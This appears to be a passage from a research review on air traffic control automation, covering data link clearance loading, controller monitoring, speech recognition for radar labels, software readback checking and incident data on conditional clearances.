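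The researchers also looked for harmful effects. In one test, a controller cancelled a descent by voice, and 30 seconds later a data link message ordering that descent appeared. Three of the 16 pilots in each group answered the cancelled message wrongly, so speech did not seem to make the message more persuasive. Pilots responded to calls meant for aircraft with similar call signs seven times in each condition.

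Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16 airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator (*NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm*, 2015). With speech, the crews looked down more often but more briefly, and spent less time looking down overall. Most pilots found speech helpful, though those from major airlines were less enthusiastic.

However, speech may weaken the checks between pilots. In Rehmann and Mogford's simulators, when a digitised voice read the text, the pilot flying looked at the message display less often and the other pilot read messages aloud less often. Speech also conveys only the message, so neither pilot learns from it what the FMS has loaded. If the FMS leaves out the 10,000-foot limit at BOLDR, both pilots hear the correct limit, but one of them still has to check the route to notice that it is missing.

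### Why good routine performance says little about rare errors

Response times and workload ratings can't show whether a crew checked what it loaded. A crew that presses LOAD and skips the review will answer sooner and report less work than a crew that compares every waypoint with the message. The skipped review would become apparent only if the load were wrong, and these experiments included no planned loading faults.

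They were also too small for researchers to rely on naturally occurring faults. About 460 of the 920 messages in Martin and colleagues' experiment came on flights where loading was available, and many of those could not be loaded or came by voice. Suppose that all 460 had been loaded and that one load in 1,000 contained an error, the middle rate in the earlier invented example. The ten crews would have had about a 63% chance of encountering no errors. To collect 30 errors and see how many the crews caught, researchers would need about 30,000 loads, or at least 65 experiments of this size.

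## Experiments comparing controllers who monitor with controllers who control

A controller can stop a bad clearance before sending it, while the crew can check it only afterward. The controller also often has information that the crew lacks. For example, a crew cleared to cross BOLDR at 10,000 feet has little chance of knowing that another aircraft is already due to cross there at the same altitude.

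Controllers can also catch errors that a crew has missed. For example, a controller may see on radar that an aircraft is too high after a runway change deleted the limit at BOLDR. Automation that made controllers slower to notice such errors would weaken the check on crews' mistakes as well as on controllers' own mistakes.

Most of the relevant experiments tested automation that took over the work of keeping aircraft apart or of searching for conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together). Automatic loading, by contrast, relieves controllers only of speaking or retyping a clearance they have already chosen.

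### Watching traffic instead of controlling it

In the 1990s, American planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of each other while controllers mostly watched. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, tested how this might affect controllers. Controllers from several en route centres worked four half-hour scenarios in an invented sector, with moderate or heavy traffic. They either controlled the aircraft as usual or watched without giving instructions or talking to the pilots.

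The researchers asked questions about the traffic during each run and timed the answers. Controllers answered more slowly when they were only monitoring. Heavier traffic made no difference to their awareness when they were in control, but reduced it sharply when they were monitoring. They also remembered the positions of fewer aircraft after monitoring. Yet they rated their awareness as equally good in both roles, and their workload as lower when monitoring. A controller who has lost track of the traffic may therefore feel no need to look more closely.

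Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) measured how well controllers found conflicts when controlling traffic and when only monitoring it. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of the experiment, 14 certified controllers took part, although the study's abstract gives 18. Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and heavy traffic 17. Controllers had to find potential conflicts and resolve them with clearances when in control, but when monitoring they only clicked a button to show that they had seen one. The researchers used the same traffic in both roles and disguised it by rotating the sector and changing the call signs.

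Controllers missed 65% of the potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic. Whether they were controlling or monitoring made no significant difference to either figure, but it did affect how early they noticed conflicts. On average, they flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead when in control and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. The whole difference arose in heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by nearly two minutes. That estimate presumably rests on fairly few events, because controllers detected only about a third of the conflicts in heavy traffic. In two minutes, an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 15 nautical miles, three times the five miles by which American en route controllers normally separate aircraft.

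These results fit poorly with the usual complacency explanation. If competing tasks cause the misses, controllers who only monitor should do better than controllers who must also resolve conflicts, but they did worse when it mattered. The out-of-the-loop explanation fits better, and there was some evidence of the loss of knowledge it predicts. Controllers recalled 17% of altitudes correctly after controlling and 6% after monitoring, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their memory for aircraft positions was poor in both roles and did not differ between them, whereas it did in Willems and Truitt's experiment.

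The delay may also occur because controllers who monitor pilots choosing their own routes have to guess where each aircraft is going and why. A controller who has just sent an aircraft down to 10,000 feet already knows. The advantage of active control may therefore come from deciding what the aircraft should do, and controllers who use automatic loading still make that decision.

Galster, Duley and colleagues (2001), in *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, found that controllers monitoring aircraft that separated themselves had difficulty detecting conflicts when the airspace was crowded. This agrees with the high miss rate in heavy traffic described above. But the experiment compared levels of traffic, so it is evidence that monitoring crowded airspace is hard, and provides little evidence about whether controlling it would have been easier.

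### When a warning aid misses a conflict

An earlier experiment found no consistent sign that a conflict-warning aid made people complacent. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people work on a simulated air traffic task for two hours, with or without an aid that announced conflicts. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. People who had the aid responded more slowly to the first failure but not to the second.

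Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the session might have been too short for complacency to develop. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh argued instead that Thackray and Touchstone's participants had only one task and could give it their full attention. In their own study, participants missed almost nothing when monitoring was their only task.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in simulated free flight. In their first experiment, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable conflict-detection aid than without it. In the second, the aid failed to announce one conflict. Fewer controllers detected that conflict with the aid than when they searched manually, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less.

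Measuring eye movements partly addresses the criticism that complacency research is circular, because the researchers measured monitoring separately from the misses. The link between monitoring and misses is still a correlation, since some controllers may both look at the radar less and be slower to recognise a conflict when they do look.

One failure also gives only one yes-or-no result per controller in each condition. If the true detection rates were 75% by hand and 50% with the aid (invented figures), an experimenter comparing two separate groups would need about 58 controllers in each to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Testing the same controllers in both conditions can reduce that number, but the result would still depend on one conflict. A different conflict, on a quieter part of the screen or between faster aircraft, might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

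The comparison with Thackray and Touchstone fits the idea that complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks, because controlling traffic normally involves several tasks at once. But the two experiments also differed in their participants, their displays and the reliability of their aids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competing tasks.

This finding is relevant to the automatic conflict test that the American ground system runs on altitudes requested by data link. A controller who approves a request because the test found no conflict relies on a warning aid much as these controllers did. If the test misses a conflict, a controller who has not looked at the radar has no other way to find it before the clearance goes out. The same controller might check an altitude they chose themselves more carefully, because they had to look at the traffic to choose it.

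### The FAA's test of data link for controllers

The closest experiment to automatic loading on the ground is an FAA evaluation in which controllers composed and sent the clearances themselves. *En Route Data Communications* (Willems, Hah and Schulz, 2010) analysed 12 teams, each with a radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and a data controller, who assists. The controllers averaged 20 years' experience. Each team worked 12 runs of about 50 minutes, at roughly one and a half times the traffic the sector would normally accept. The share of aircraft with data link was 0%, 10%, 50% or 100%.

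Radio calls and rated workload fell when at least half the aircraft had data link. Controllers also reported less workload when all the data link aircraft could load clearances into the FMS than when only half could. The researchers represented aircraft without this ability by making their pilots respond more slowly, so the benefit to controllers came from shorter delays and fewer messages that timed out. It does not concern the detection of errors.

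The evaluation compared four ways of entering a clearance: by keyboard, by filling in a form, by drawing or selecting on the radar display, and with all of these together. Controllers preferred the combination and disliked the form, which took too long and covered part of the traffic. Of the 57,498 entries of all kinds that they made across these runs, they abandoned 21%, and the system recorded 3.7% as errors. In the runs that varied the share of equipped aircraft, radar controllers made fewer entry errors as that share rose, possibly because they used the keyboard less.

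These counts probably leave out the most dangerous mistakes. A computer can reject an entry in the wrong format, but 11,000 typed in place of 10,000 is still a valid altitude. The researchers did not plant such errors to test whether controllers noticed them before sending.

In 144 runs, the researchers recorded ten cases of aircraft coming too close together, not counting those caused by simulation pilots or faulty equipment.

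| Aircraft with data link | Runs | Incidents | Incidents per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 96 | 6 | 6 |
| 100% | 18 | 4 | 22 |

The text of the FAA report mistakenly gives 22 incidents at 100%, where 22 is the percentage.

This pattern deserves attention, but ten incidents are too few to establish it. If the four incidents in the 18 fully equipped runs had fallen at random among those runs and the 12 voice-only runs, all four would have occurred in the fully equipped runs about one time in nine. Adding the 10% runs to the voice-only runs lowers that chance to about one in 64, but this means combining conditions after seeing the results. Three of the 12 teams also accounted for six of the ten incidents. Willems and colleagues did not formally test the pattern and reported only the tendency.

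If the increase is real, delay is one possible cause. The researchers had told controllers to speak to the pilot when a situation was urgent, but in two of the incidents controllers used data link instead. In the published logs of the last five incidents, simulated pilots acted on altitude messages roughly 25 to 70 seconds after a controller sent them. A delay that long is too slow for aircraft already closing on each other, though it is acceptable for a shortcut.

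Another possibility is that controllers used their spare time to do more. They gave more clearances as the share of equipped aircraft rose, mainly new routes for eastbound flights in clear weather. Willems and colleagues think these were mostly shortcuts that controllers offered when they had time. A shortcut helps the flight but changes the traffic pattern and can put two aircraft on the same line. In one incident, controllers sent two aircraft direct to the same pair of waypoints, and the faster one caught up with the slower as it climbed. The software that should have warned them of the conflict did not activate.

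The freed-attention explanation depends on people using the saved time for checking, but these controllers appear to have used at least some of it for more traffic management. That may benefit the airlines, but it gives little reason to expect controllers to detect errors better.

Data link may also weaken the check between the two controllers. A controller can hear a colleague speak a clearance, but has to notice a change on the screen to know that the colleague has sent a message. In normal American operations at the time, the data controller shared the radar controller's radar display and did not issue clearances. In the experiment, both had full radar displays and could send messages, and they hardly ever looked at each other's screens. Three of the seven groups of controllers interviewed wanted the display to show which controller had taken an action.

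### An altitude that never reached the aircraft

One incident shows how a ground record can separate from what an aircraft is doing. The simulated flight NWA3605 had received a clearance to 33,000 feet by data link, and its pilot had carried it out. The rest of the log runs as follows, in minutes and seconds from the start of the run:

1. At 25:49, the data controller typed 28,000 feet for the aircraft into the ground system, but did not send it as a data link message.
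2. At 26:34, the radar controller offered the aircraft to the next sector.
3. At 29:10, the data controller released it to the next sector's radio frequency.
4. At 29:52, the pilot switched frequency. The log contains no descent to 28,000 feet.

The aircraft never descended and later came too close to another aircraft. Willems and colleagues noted that somebody still had to check the audio recording to learn whether the pilot had received a spoken clearance. The controllers may have forgotten to give one, or the pilot may have heard it and failed to act.

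Either way, two controllers had about four minutes to notice before the aircraft left their frequency. The simulator's labels had a symbol for an aircraft above its assigned altitude, so the evidence was probably on the screen beside the aircraft. This is only one case, in a simulator with unfamiliar symbols, but it illustrates the danger better than undetected conflicts between free-flying aircraft do, because the controllers had made the decision and the record agreed with it, but the aircraft did not follow it.

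Automation could prevent the first version of this mistake, in which a controller updates the ground system but forgets to send the message. A single action could do both. The simulator offered this through a single extra key, but controllers had to choose it for each entry.

The same connection would make another mistake harder to notice. Suppose a controller means to assign 10,000 feet at BOLDR but types 11,000. With voice, the controller might still say 10,000, and somebody could notice the aircraft descending below the altitude on its label. With a single entry, the label, the conflict-warning software and the aircraft would all receive 11,000. The aircraft would fly as the display predicted, and the crew would have no reason to object. Only a controller who remembered the intended altitude, or a warning about other traffic, could reveal the error.

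### Deciding when to step in

A controller who notices something odd still has to decide whether it is an error. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) gave working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers the rules of a future system in which aircraft would largely manage themselves. The participants then worked together through invented incidents, such as a thunderstorm, a loss of cabin pressure or a communication failure. The controllers managed by exception, stepping in only if something went wrong.

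The controllers had difficulty deciding when to step in. If they did so early, they had little evidence to justify it and created work for themselves, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. A computer alarm with a fixed threshold did not solve the problem, because designers typically set such thresholds too early or too late. These were discussions of a system that did not exist, so they explain the difficulty but do not show how often controllers would step in at the wrong time.

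The missing altitude limit at BOLDR creates the same dilemma, although automatic loading uses management by consent. On the descent in the earlier example, the aircraft would be at about 22,200 feet thirty miles before BOLDR. It could still comply by descending 28% more steeply than usual, so a controller might reasonably assume that the crew planned to do so. Ten miles before BOLDR, it would be at about 15,900 feet and would have to descend 85% more steeply than usual. By then the controller could be fairly sure of the error, but the crew might be unable to correct it in time.

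A controller can resolve this dilemma by asking the crew about its planned descent, which takes one radio call. Asking every crew would cancel much of what data link saves.

### What carries over to automatic loading

Applying the results of free-flight experiments to automation assumes that losing authority affects controllers in the same way whether pilots or automation take it over. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) argues that the effects may be similar. That is plausible for controllers who no longer decide anything, but much less plausible for those who still make every decision and have only stopped retyping clearances.

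An experiment that automated different stages of the work separately could show which stage matters. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, attempted this with eight people and a simplified simulation. The automation either gathered information about aircraft, organised it in a table, recommended solutions to conflicts, or carried out actions. It switched on when a participant did badly on a second task, watching a gauge, which the researchers took as a sign of overload. They occasionally blanked the screen and asked participants about the most important aircraft.

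Participants had the best overall awareness when automation gathered information, and significantly worse awareness when it carried out actions. They also landed fewer aircraft when they returned to manual control after automation had carried out actions or made recommendations. At first sight, this suggests that letting automation carry out actions is harmful even when people still make the decisions.

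In this simulation, however, "carrying out actions" meant handing each aircraft to an automatic tower 20 miles from the centre of the display, which then took full responsibility for it. The research question was suitable, but this form of automation was not, because participants lost the aircraft altogether instead of having their chosen clearance sent for them. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the 240 sets of answers came from only eight people.

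| Study | What controllers no longer had to do | Main result | Relevance to automatic loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willems and Truitt | Decide on and give clearances | Less awareness, which they did not notice | By analogy only |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001 | Decide on and give clearances | Later detection in heavy traffic | By analogy only |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Search for every conflict unaided | Fewer caught the one the aid missed | Direct where controllers rely on an automatic conflict check before sending |
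| Perry and colleagues | One stage of the work at a time | Less awareness when automation took over aircraft | Weak |
| Willems and colleagues | Speak clearances to equipped aircraft | Lower workload, and a few more incidents | Direct, but with no planted errors |

The National Research Council warned in 1997 that most knowledge about automation came from cockpits, and that not all of it would apply to air traffic control. In research on automatic loading, pilots have faced planted clearance errors and planted loading errors, but the controllers in these experiments faced neither. The controllers' results support a concern about the last of their tasks, noticing that an aircraft is not doing what it should, because that depends on looking at the radar. They give less support to a concern about the moment before sending a clearance, when the controller has just been thinking about the aircraft.

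An experiment could test both explanations. Controllers would choose their own clearances throughout. In half the runs, a single action would send the clearance and update the ground system, and in the other half, controllers would speak the clearance and type it separately. The researchers would occasionally change an altitude just before the controller sent it, and occasionally have an aircraft deviate from its clearance. If controllers using the single action caught the changed altitudes equally often but noticed the deviating aircraft later, the delay would come from how they watched the radar after sending the clearance. If they missed more of the changed altitudes, speaking or typing the clearance would have been a useful check.

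## Speech recognition that fills in the controller's entries

Apron controllers direct aircraft around the parking stands and nearby taxiways. At Frankfurt Airport, they would have to enter every spoken taxi clearance in the ground system by hand from 2024, according to the German Aerospace Center's article *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control*. The entries would improve safety, but in the worst case the extra work could reduce the number of take-offs and landings. Speech recognition software can make most of these entries from what the controller says.

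### From the spoken clearance to the radar label

DLR and Austro Control, Austria's air traffic control provider, tested a speech recognition system for approaches to Vienna. It fills in the controller's entries from spoken instructions such as "Air Serbia seven echo lima, descend four thousand feet". Ahrenhold and colleagues describe the system in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, a collection edited by Helmke and Ohneiser (2024).

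1. The controller presses the microphone button and speaks. The software starts turning the speech into words at once, and keeps revising them until the controller releases the button.
2. It compares the spoken callsign with the aircraft that radar shows in the area, and settles on ASL7EL.
3. It extracts the type of command and the value, in this case a descent to 4,000 feet.
4. The value appears in purple in the aircraft's radar label. The controller can click a green tick to accept it, reject it, or pick another value from a menu.
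5. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the system accepts the value.

The ten-second rule makes this management by exception, because a controller who is looking elsewhere lets the label change without having agreed to anything.

The software can correct many recognition mistakes by checking the words against the current traffic. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for Frankfurt that transcribes "lufthansa four two two" as "lufthansa four to two" but still finds the right aircraft. It also discards commands that make no sense together, such as instructions to taxi to two different parking stands in one transmission. But such rules only catch errors the designers anticipated. A wrong altitude usually gets through because 5,000 feet is as plausible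 as 4,000.

### What one misheard digit does

Suppose the controller says "four thousand" but the software writes "five thousand" in the label. The pilot hears, reads back and descends to 4,000, so only the label is wrong, and the readback gives the controller no reason to suspect an error.

If the aircraft starts at 8,000 feet and descends at 1,500 feet a minute, its descent is consistent with a clearance to either 5,000 or 4,000 feet for the first two minutes. During that time, the controller sees 5,000 in the label, concludes that 4,000 is free, and clears a second aircraft to 4,000 on a crossing path. Both aircraft are now going to 4,000 feet, but software that predicts conflicts from the cleared altitudes gives no warning because it calculates that they will pass 1,000 feet apart.

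Once the first aircraft descends through 5,000 feet, a program that compares its altitude with the cleared one can raise an alarm, 40 seconds before the aircraft reaches 4,000 feet. A short-term alert that projects the radar tracks forward may also warn the controller. Ahrenhold and colleagues say that tools of this kind would prevent any critical event. This claim is too confident, because some of the tools rely on the cleared altitude, which is the value that is wrong. Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, noting that combining speech recognition with conflict detection may need a detailed assessment, which their own did not include.

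Speech recognition can also reveal that a controller has misspoken. A controller who means 5,000 but says 4,000 will probably type 5,000, so the label will show the intended altitude rather than the one the pilot heard. With speech recognition, 4,000 appears in the label within seconds, and a controller who looks at it can correct the clearance before the aircraft has descended far.

### Wrong and missing entries in the Vienna trial

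Twelve Austro Control controllers tested the system in DLR's simulator in Braunschweig between September and November 2022. Each worked four 35-minute runs, two with speech recognition and two with mouse entry only. The runs had either 30 or 42 arrivals an hour.

The software correctly recognised 92.5% of the commands that belonged in the label, got 2.4% wrong, and entered nothing for most of the rest. It misrecognised 3.1% of words overall, but between 0.7% and 8.2% for individual controllers. Given a perfect transcript, it would have extracted 99.3% of the commands correctly, so nearly all the errors came from the transcription. Without the list of aircraft from radar, recognition of complete commands would have fallen from 92.1% to 66.9%, and the share of wrong commands would have risen from 2.8% to 22.1%.

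Speech technology has advanced since 2022, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The trial is still valuable for what it shows about people, because the researchers also measured the errors left in the labels after the controllers had made their corrections. They transcribed every clearance by hand from the recordings, worked out what each label should have contained, and compared that with its actual contents.

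In their first count, Ahrenhold and colleagues found wrong or missing values for 11.6% of commands with mouse entry and 3.4% with speech recognition. (Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues print 617 errors for mouse entry, which would be 9.8%, but the rows of the original table add up to 736, which matches the 11.6%.) This count overstated the errors, especially for mouse entry, because it included headings given together with a landing approach clearance, which do not need an entry, and counted some wrong values twice. After correcting this, they found 445 errors in 6,317 commands with mouse entry (7.0%) and 198 in 6,384 with speech recognition (3.1%).

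| Type of entry | Wrong or missing, mouse entry | Wrong or missing, speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Speed | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Heading | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Waypoint | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Arrival route | 33.6% | 8.0% |
| Rate of descent | 23.8% | 9.4% |
| Approach clearance or change of frequency | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| All | 7.0% | 3.1% |

Much of the improvement came from headings and arrival routes, which Vienna controllers often do not enter in their normal work. Without these two types of entry, the error rate was still lower with speech recognition (2.9%) than with mouse entry (4.6%). Altitude errors, which matter most for conflict warnings, fell by half.

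Speech recognition did not help with waypoints. Fewer spoken waypoints were missing from the labels, but the number of waypoints that nobody had spoken rose from 11 to 24. The results for approach clearances and frequency changes were worse with speech recognition. These values appeared in a line of the label that was visible only when the controller moved the mouse over it, so a controller could easily overlook a mistake.

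### How many of the software's errors controllers corrected

The software failed to fill in 7.5% of commands correctly, or about 480 out of 6,400. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that controllers corrected or entered only half of these, and that 219 errors remained.

Speech recognition therefore reduced the total number of errors, although the controllers were poor at correcting its mistakes. Without their corrections, about 7.5% of the entries would have been wrong or missing, close to the 7.0% with mouse entry. Nearly all of the advantage in the corrected count came from their corrections.

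Even the figure of one half may be too high. The log of the runs with speech recognition contains only 126 clicks that put a new value into a label. Some of the other errors probably disappeared when a controller deleted a value or repeated the clearance, and the controller may have done so for unrelated reasons.

However, controllers may notice an error and choose not to correct it. In early simulations for the Frankfurt system, Kleinert and colleagues saw that controllers did not correct every error, because the simulated pilots followed the spoken instruction whatever the system displayed. One Frankfurt controller said that a recognition error was acceptable if the pilot carried out the instruction correctly, and that false alarms were the worst that could happen. The Air Serbia example shows that an alarm can also be missing. Neither trial tracked the controllers' eyes, so there is no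 way to tell how many errors they noticed but left uncorrected.

Better software would probably change this behaviour. In the Vienna trial, a controller gave about 266 label commands per run and met about 20 recognition failures, enough to be reminded often to check. If the software were right 99% of the time, the controller would meet fewer than three failures per run. The laboratory experiments on complacency suggest that controllers would then catch a smaller share of them. Even if controllers caught none, the labels would still be more accurate than in 2022, because only 1% of the entries would be wrong. But controllers would have more reason to trust the label when planning the next clearance, so each remaining error could do more harm.

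### Workload and the time needed for checking

In 14 hours of simulation, controllers spent 12,700 seconds entering clearances with the mouse, about a quarter of the total time. With speech recognition they spent 405 seconds. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out the time needed to read what the software has entered. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024) include this time in *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates* and find a saving of more than a third. That saving implies that checking the entries took at most about 8,000 seconds, or 1.3 seconds per command.

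Controllers had more attention to spare with speech recognition. For ten minutes of each run, they could do a side task, naming the colour a word was printed in. In heavy traffic, they averaged 34 correct answers with speech recognition and 20 without it. In medium traffic, they averaged 48 and 34. Their ratings of workload during the runs fell from 2.87 to 2.63 on a five-point scale, but one of the later questionnaires showed no reliable overall change.

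This supports part of the freed-attention explanation, but the trial did not test whether the controllers noticed conflicts or deviating aircraft any sooner.

### Two judgements that the errors are harmless

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues identified eight ways speech recognition could fail, such as putting a command in the wrong aircraft's label, and concluded that none had a significant effect on safety. The severity ratings came from a workshop with three controllers, the designers and safety experts. The group reasoned that wrong labels already occur with manual entry and that existing monitoring tools would stop them from becoming dangerous. The Vienna results support the first point well, but the second is weaker because some of these tools use the wrong value themselves.

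The assessment also set a limit of 2.5% for wrongly recognised commands. The Vienna system met it with 2.4%, but that figure covers only the commands shown in the label and leaves out details such as units. The rate for all commands, with those details included, was 2.8%.

The Frankfurt system went further and carried out every plausible command without asking the controller to confirm it. Fourteen apron controllers tested it in a simulator in the summer of 2022. It recognised 88.7% of their commands, and 91.8% when the researchers later reran the recordings with the transmissions properly separated. Kleinert and colleagues had analysed possible failures and found none with an unacceptable risk. This was partly because apron controllers are not responsible for the runways, where aircraft move faster and there is less time to notice a mistake. The system also had no automatic alarms that a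 wrong entry could make unreliable. Neither condition holds for approach control, so the Frankfurt analysis cannot justify the ten-second rule in Vienna.

Designers can avoid almost all wrong entries if they let the software leave more entries blank. In a Spanish simulation with two controllers, described by Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues, the software highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it among the flight plans. It never highlighted a wrong aircraft, but it missed many. The controllers said they would rather have more callsigns recognised and put up with an occasional error.

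### Comparing the readback with the clearance

Software that transcribes both controllers and pilots can also check readbacks. It extracts the callsign, command and value from each transmission and alerts the controller if the pilot's readback differs from the instruction. In 2021, Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues aimed to detect more than half of all readback errors with a false alarm rate below 10% (*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*).

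A later presentation published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, gives results for 87 wrong readbacks and about 2,200 correct ones. The software detected 72 of the errors (83%) and raised 163 false alarms. The presentation gives a false alarm rate of 69%, which is the share of all alerts that were false. As a share of correct readbacks, the rate is 7.4%, so the 69% is not comparable with false alarm rates calculated that way.

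The share of false alerts also depends on how common errors are. In this test, nearly 4% of the readbacks were wrong. Suppose only 1% were wrong in daily work and a controller heard 100 readbacks an hour. The same software would raise about seven false alerts an hour and find a real error about once every 70 minutes, so 90% of its alerts would be false. A controller who gets used to dismissing false alerts may also dismiss a real one.

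Some false alarms would be useful. If the software records the controller's "four thousand" as "five thousand", the pilot's correct readback of 4,000 will not match, and the alert will draw the controller's attention to the incorrect label.

The software missed 15 of the 87 errors. Controllers who listen as carefully as before might catch some of these, but Skitka's students missed many more unannounced events with an aid than without one. A fair test would therefore compare how many readback errors a controller and the software catch together against how many a controller catches alone.

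### Language models as checkers

DLR's prototypes were not in operational use when Ahrenhold and colleagues described them in 2023. That November, DLR (2023) considered them mature enough to transfer to industry. Research in 2026 has moved towards large language models, which can handle varied wording without a separate rule for each phrase.

*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) presents a single model that transcribes radio messages, labels the parts of each one and provides the information needed to compare them. In one example, the controller tells CSA 6BC to contact another unit on 121.9. The pilot repeats the frequency but shortens the callsign to "six bravo charlie", and the system accepts the readback. The paper also shows a real readback error that the system detected.

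*SCOPE* (2026), a system for monitoring readbacks, sorts them into more categories. When a pilot shortened CHH 7566 to "CHH 75", the system's language model classed the readback as incorrect, which matched the human label, while a smaller component classed it as incomplete. When another pilot repeated a frequency correctly but in an unusual order, both components classed the readback as non-standard.

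A controller probably wants an alert for the missing digits, which could belong to another flight, but not for the unusual order. The SESAR presentation similarly distinguishes between readbacks that break the rules, those the controller should know about, and those the controller should raise with the pilot. The number of alerts a system produces, and the number that count as false, depend on how its designers define these categories.

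*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) proposes judging language models by the consequences of the errors they find or miss. In one of its examples, a controller clears a flight to 4,000 feet and the pilot reads back 5,000. In another, a pilot repeats "turn left" but leaves out the heading. The wrong altitude would lower a score based on matching words only slightly, because only one word has changed, but it could put the aircraft in conflict with other traffic.

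Language models could hide pilots' errors when used to check readbacks. They use context to work out unclear words, which helps with a noisy transmission. But if a model has just processed a clearance to 4,000 feet and the pilot's "five" is hard to make out, the context favours "four", and the model could transcribe the readback as correct. People make the same mistake when they listen for what they expect to hear. Researchers could test for it by giving a model the same unclear readback twice, once with the controller's clearance and once alone.

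## Incident reports and surveys from real operations

Pilots on ordinary flights also see what they expect to see, and some of the resulting errors end up in official records. These records are evidence that a type of error happens outside the simulator, and they often include evidence of how it happened. They rarely give its rate, because hardly anyone counts the clearances that crews handled without trouble.

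Incident reports also cover only errors that somebody noticed. If a crew loads a wrong waypoint and the controller changes the route again before the aircraft reaches it, nobody files a report. Calculating a detection rate requires counting the missed errors too, so even a very large collection of reports isn't enough. Crews also don't report most of the errors they correct within seconds.

### The Volpe Center's analysis

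For their 2022 study of complex clearances, Cardosi and Lennertz of the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center searched air traffic control staff's mandatory occurrence reports, 370 on oceanic flights and 3,796 on pilot deviations in en route airspace. Only 38 of the oceanic reports concerned deviations by pilots, and in seven of these the pilot had requested a change by data link. They also read 85 reports that commercial pilots had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary programme of NASA and the FAA.

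The regional planning group's 2020 safety data for the North Atlantic list 133 deviations from a cleared route or altitude, including some that controllers prevented.

| Cause assigned to the event | Share of 133 events |
|---|---|
| Crew flew, or meant to fly, the filed flight plan instead of the clearance | 18% |
| Poor coordination between control units | 18% |
| Crew did not follow the clearance, reason unknown | 17% |
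| Weather | 11% |
| Airline dispatch error, such as a wrongly filed route | 8% |
| Too little information | 8% |
| Mistake in entering, updating or deleting a waypoint | 7% |
| Emergency in which the crew did not follow the correct procedure | 6% |
| Readback error by voice that the controller did not correct | 5% |
| Confusion over a data link route message | 5% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, although the planning group assigned only one cause to each event. Voice readback errors and confusing route messages each caused seven events. The data do not include how many clearances crews received by voice and by data link, so the equal counts do not show that the two are equally safe.

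A crew can fly the filed plan because it misread the new clearance, forgot to load it, or loaded it but forgot to activate it. The largest category of pilot error therefore includes both mistakes that automatic loading might prevent and mistakes that it might cause. In 19 of these 24 cases, controllers stopped the error before the aircraft left its cleared route. They had either received an automatic alert that the aircraft's intended route did not match the clearance or checked the route with the crew by data link.

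Cardosi and Lennertz believe that the mandatory reports undercount loading errors. On screens that hide a route until the crew loads it, a clearance may show only CLEARED TO and the name of a position. The FAA's data link implementation team regards flying straight to that position as the most common pilot error with en route data link clearances. Yet Cardosi and Lennertz found this error in only four of the voluntary reports and in none of the more than 4,000 mandatory reports, although one mandatory report that they quote looks like an example. The crew turned directly towards the waypoint AIR because it had overlooked a line on the screen that sent it to APE first.

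### Climbing before the appointed time

The most common error with any specific data link clearance involved conditional clearances, which tell the crew to act at a later time or place. One case in Pacific airspace went as follows:

1. The aircraft was level at 29,000 feet. Because of other traffic, the controller told the crew to stay there and to climb to 30,000 feet at 23:35.
2. The crew answered WILCO.
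3. The crew climbed without waiting and reported level at 30,000 feet at 23:27, eight minutes before the climb should have begun.
4. The controller asked about the assigned altitude, and the aircraft descended again.

The crew's own report revealed the error only after the aircraft had reached the new altitude. In another case, an aircraft climbed to 40,000 feet too early and came too close to another already at that altitude. The pilot who had climbed early apologised by satellite phone and said he had never received a clearance to climb at a set time in six years of using data link over the ocean.

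*The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations* (Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost, 2019) traces many of these errors to a rare combination of two instructions. Controllers often tell crews to climb to reach an altitude by a certain time, which lets them start at once. Occasionally, controllers add an instruction before this one, telling crews not to begin the climb until a certain time. Pilots see the familiar instruction and overlook the one to wait, much as the expectation explanation predicts.

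Unlike most such studies, this one also counted messages, which makes it possible to estimate an error rate. New York's oceanic controllers sent 6,289 messages with both instructions from 2014 to 2017. Between January 2014 and June 2018, crews climbed early after 12 such messages, or about one in 500. Over the same period, crews climbed too late four times after receiving the familiar instruction alone. New York sent that instruction about 50,000 times in 2017. Per message, the combination therefore led to reported deviations at least twenty times as often as the familiar instruction alone.

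This mistake also happens over voice. A radio operator relayed only the familiar half of one such clearance, and the aircraft climbed four minutes early.

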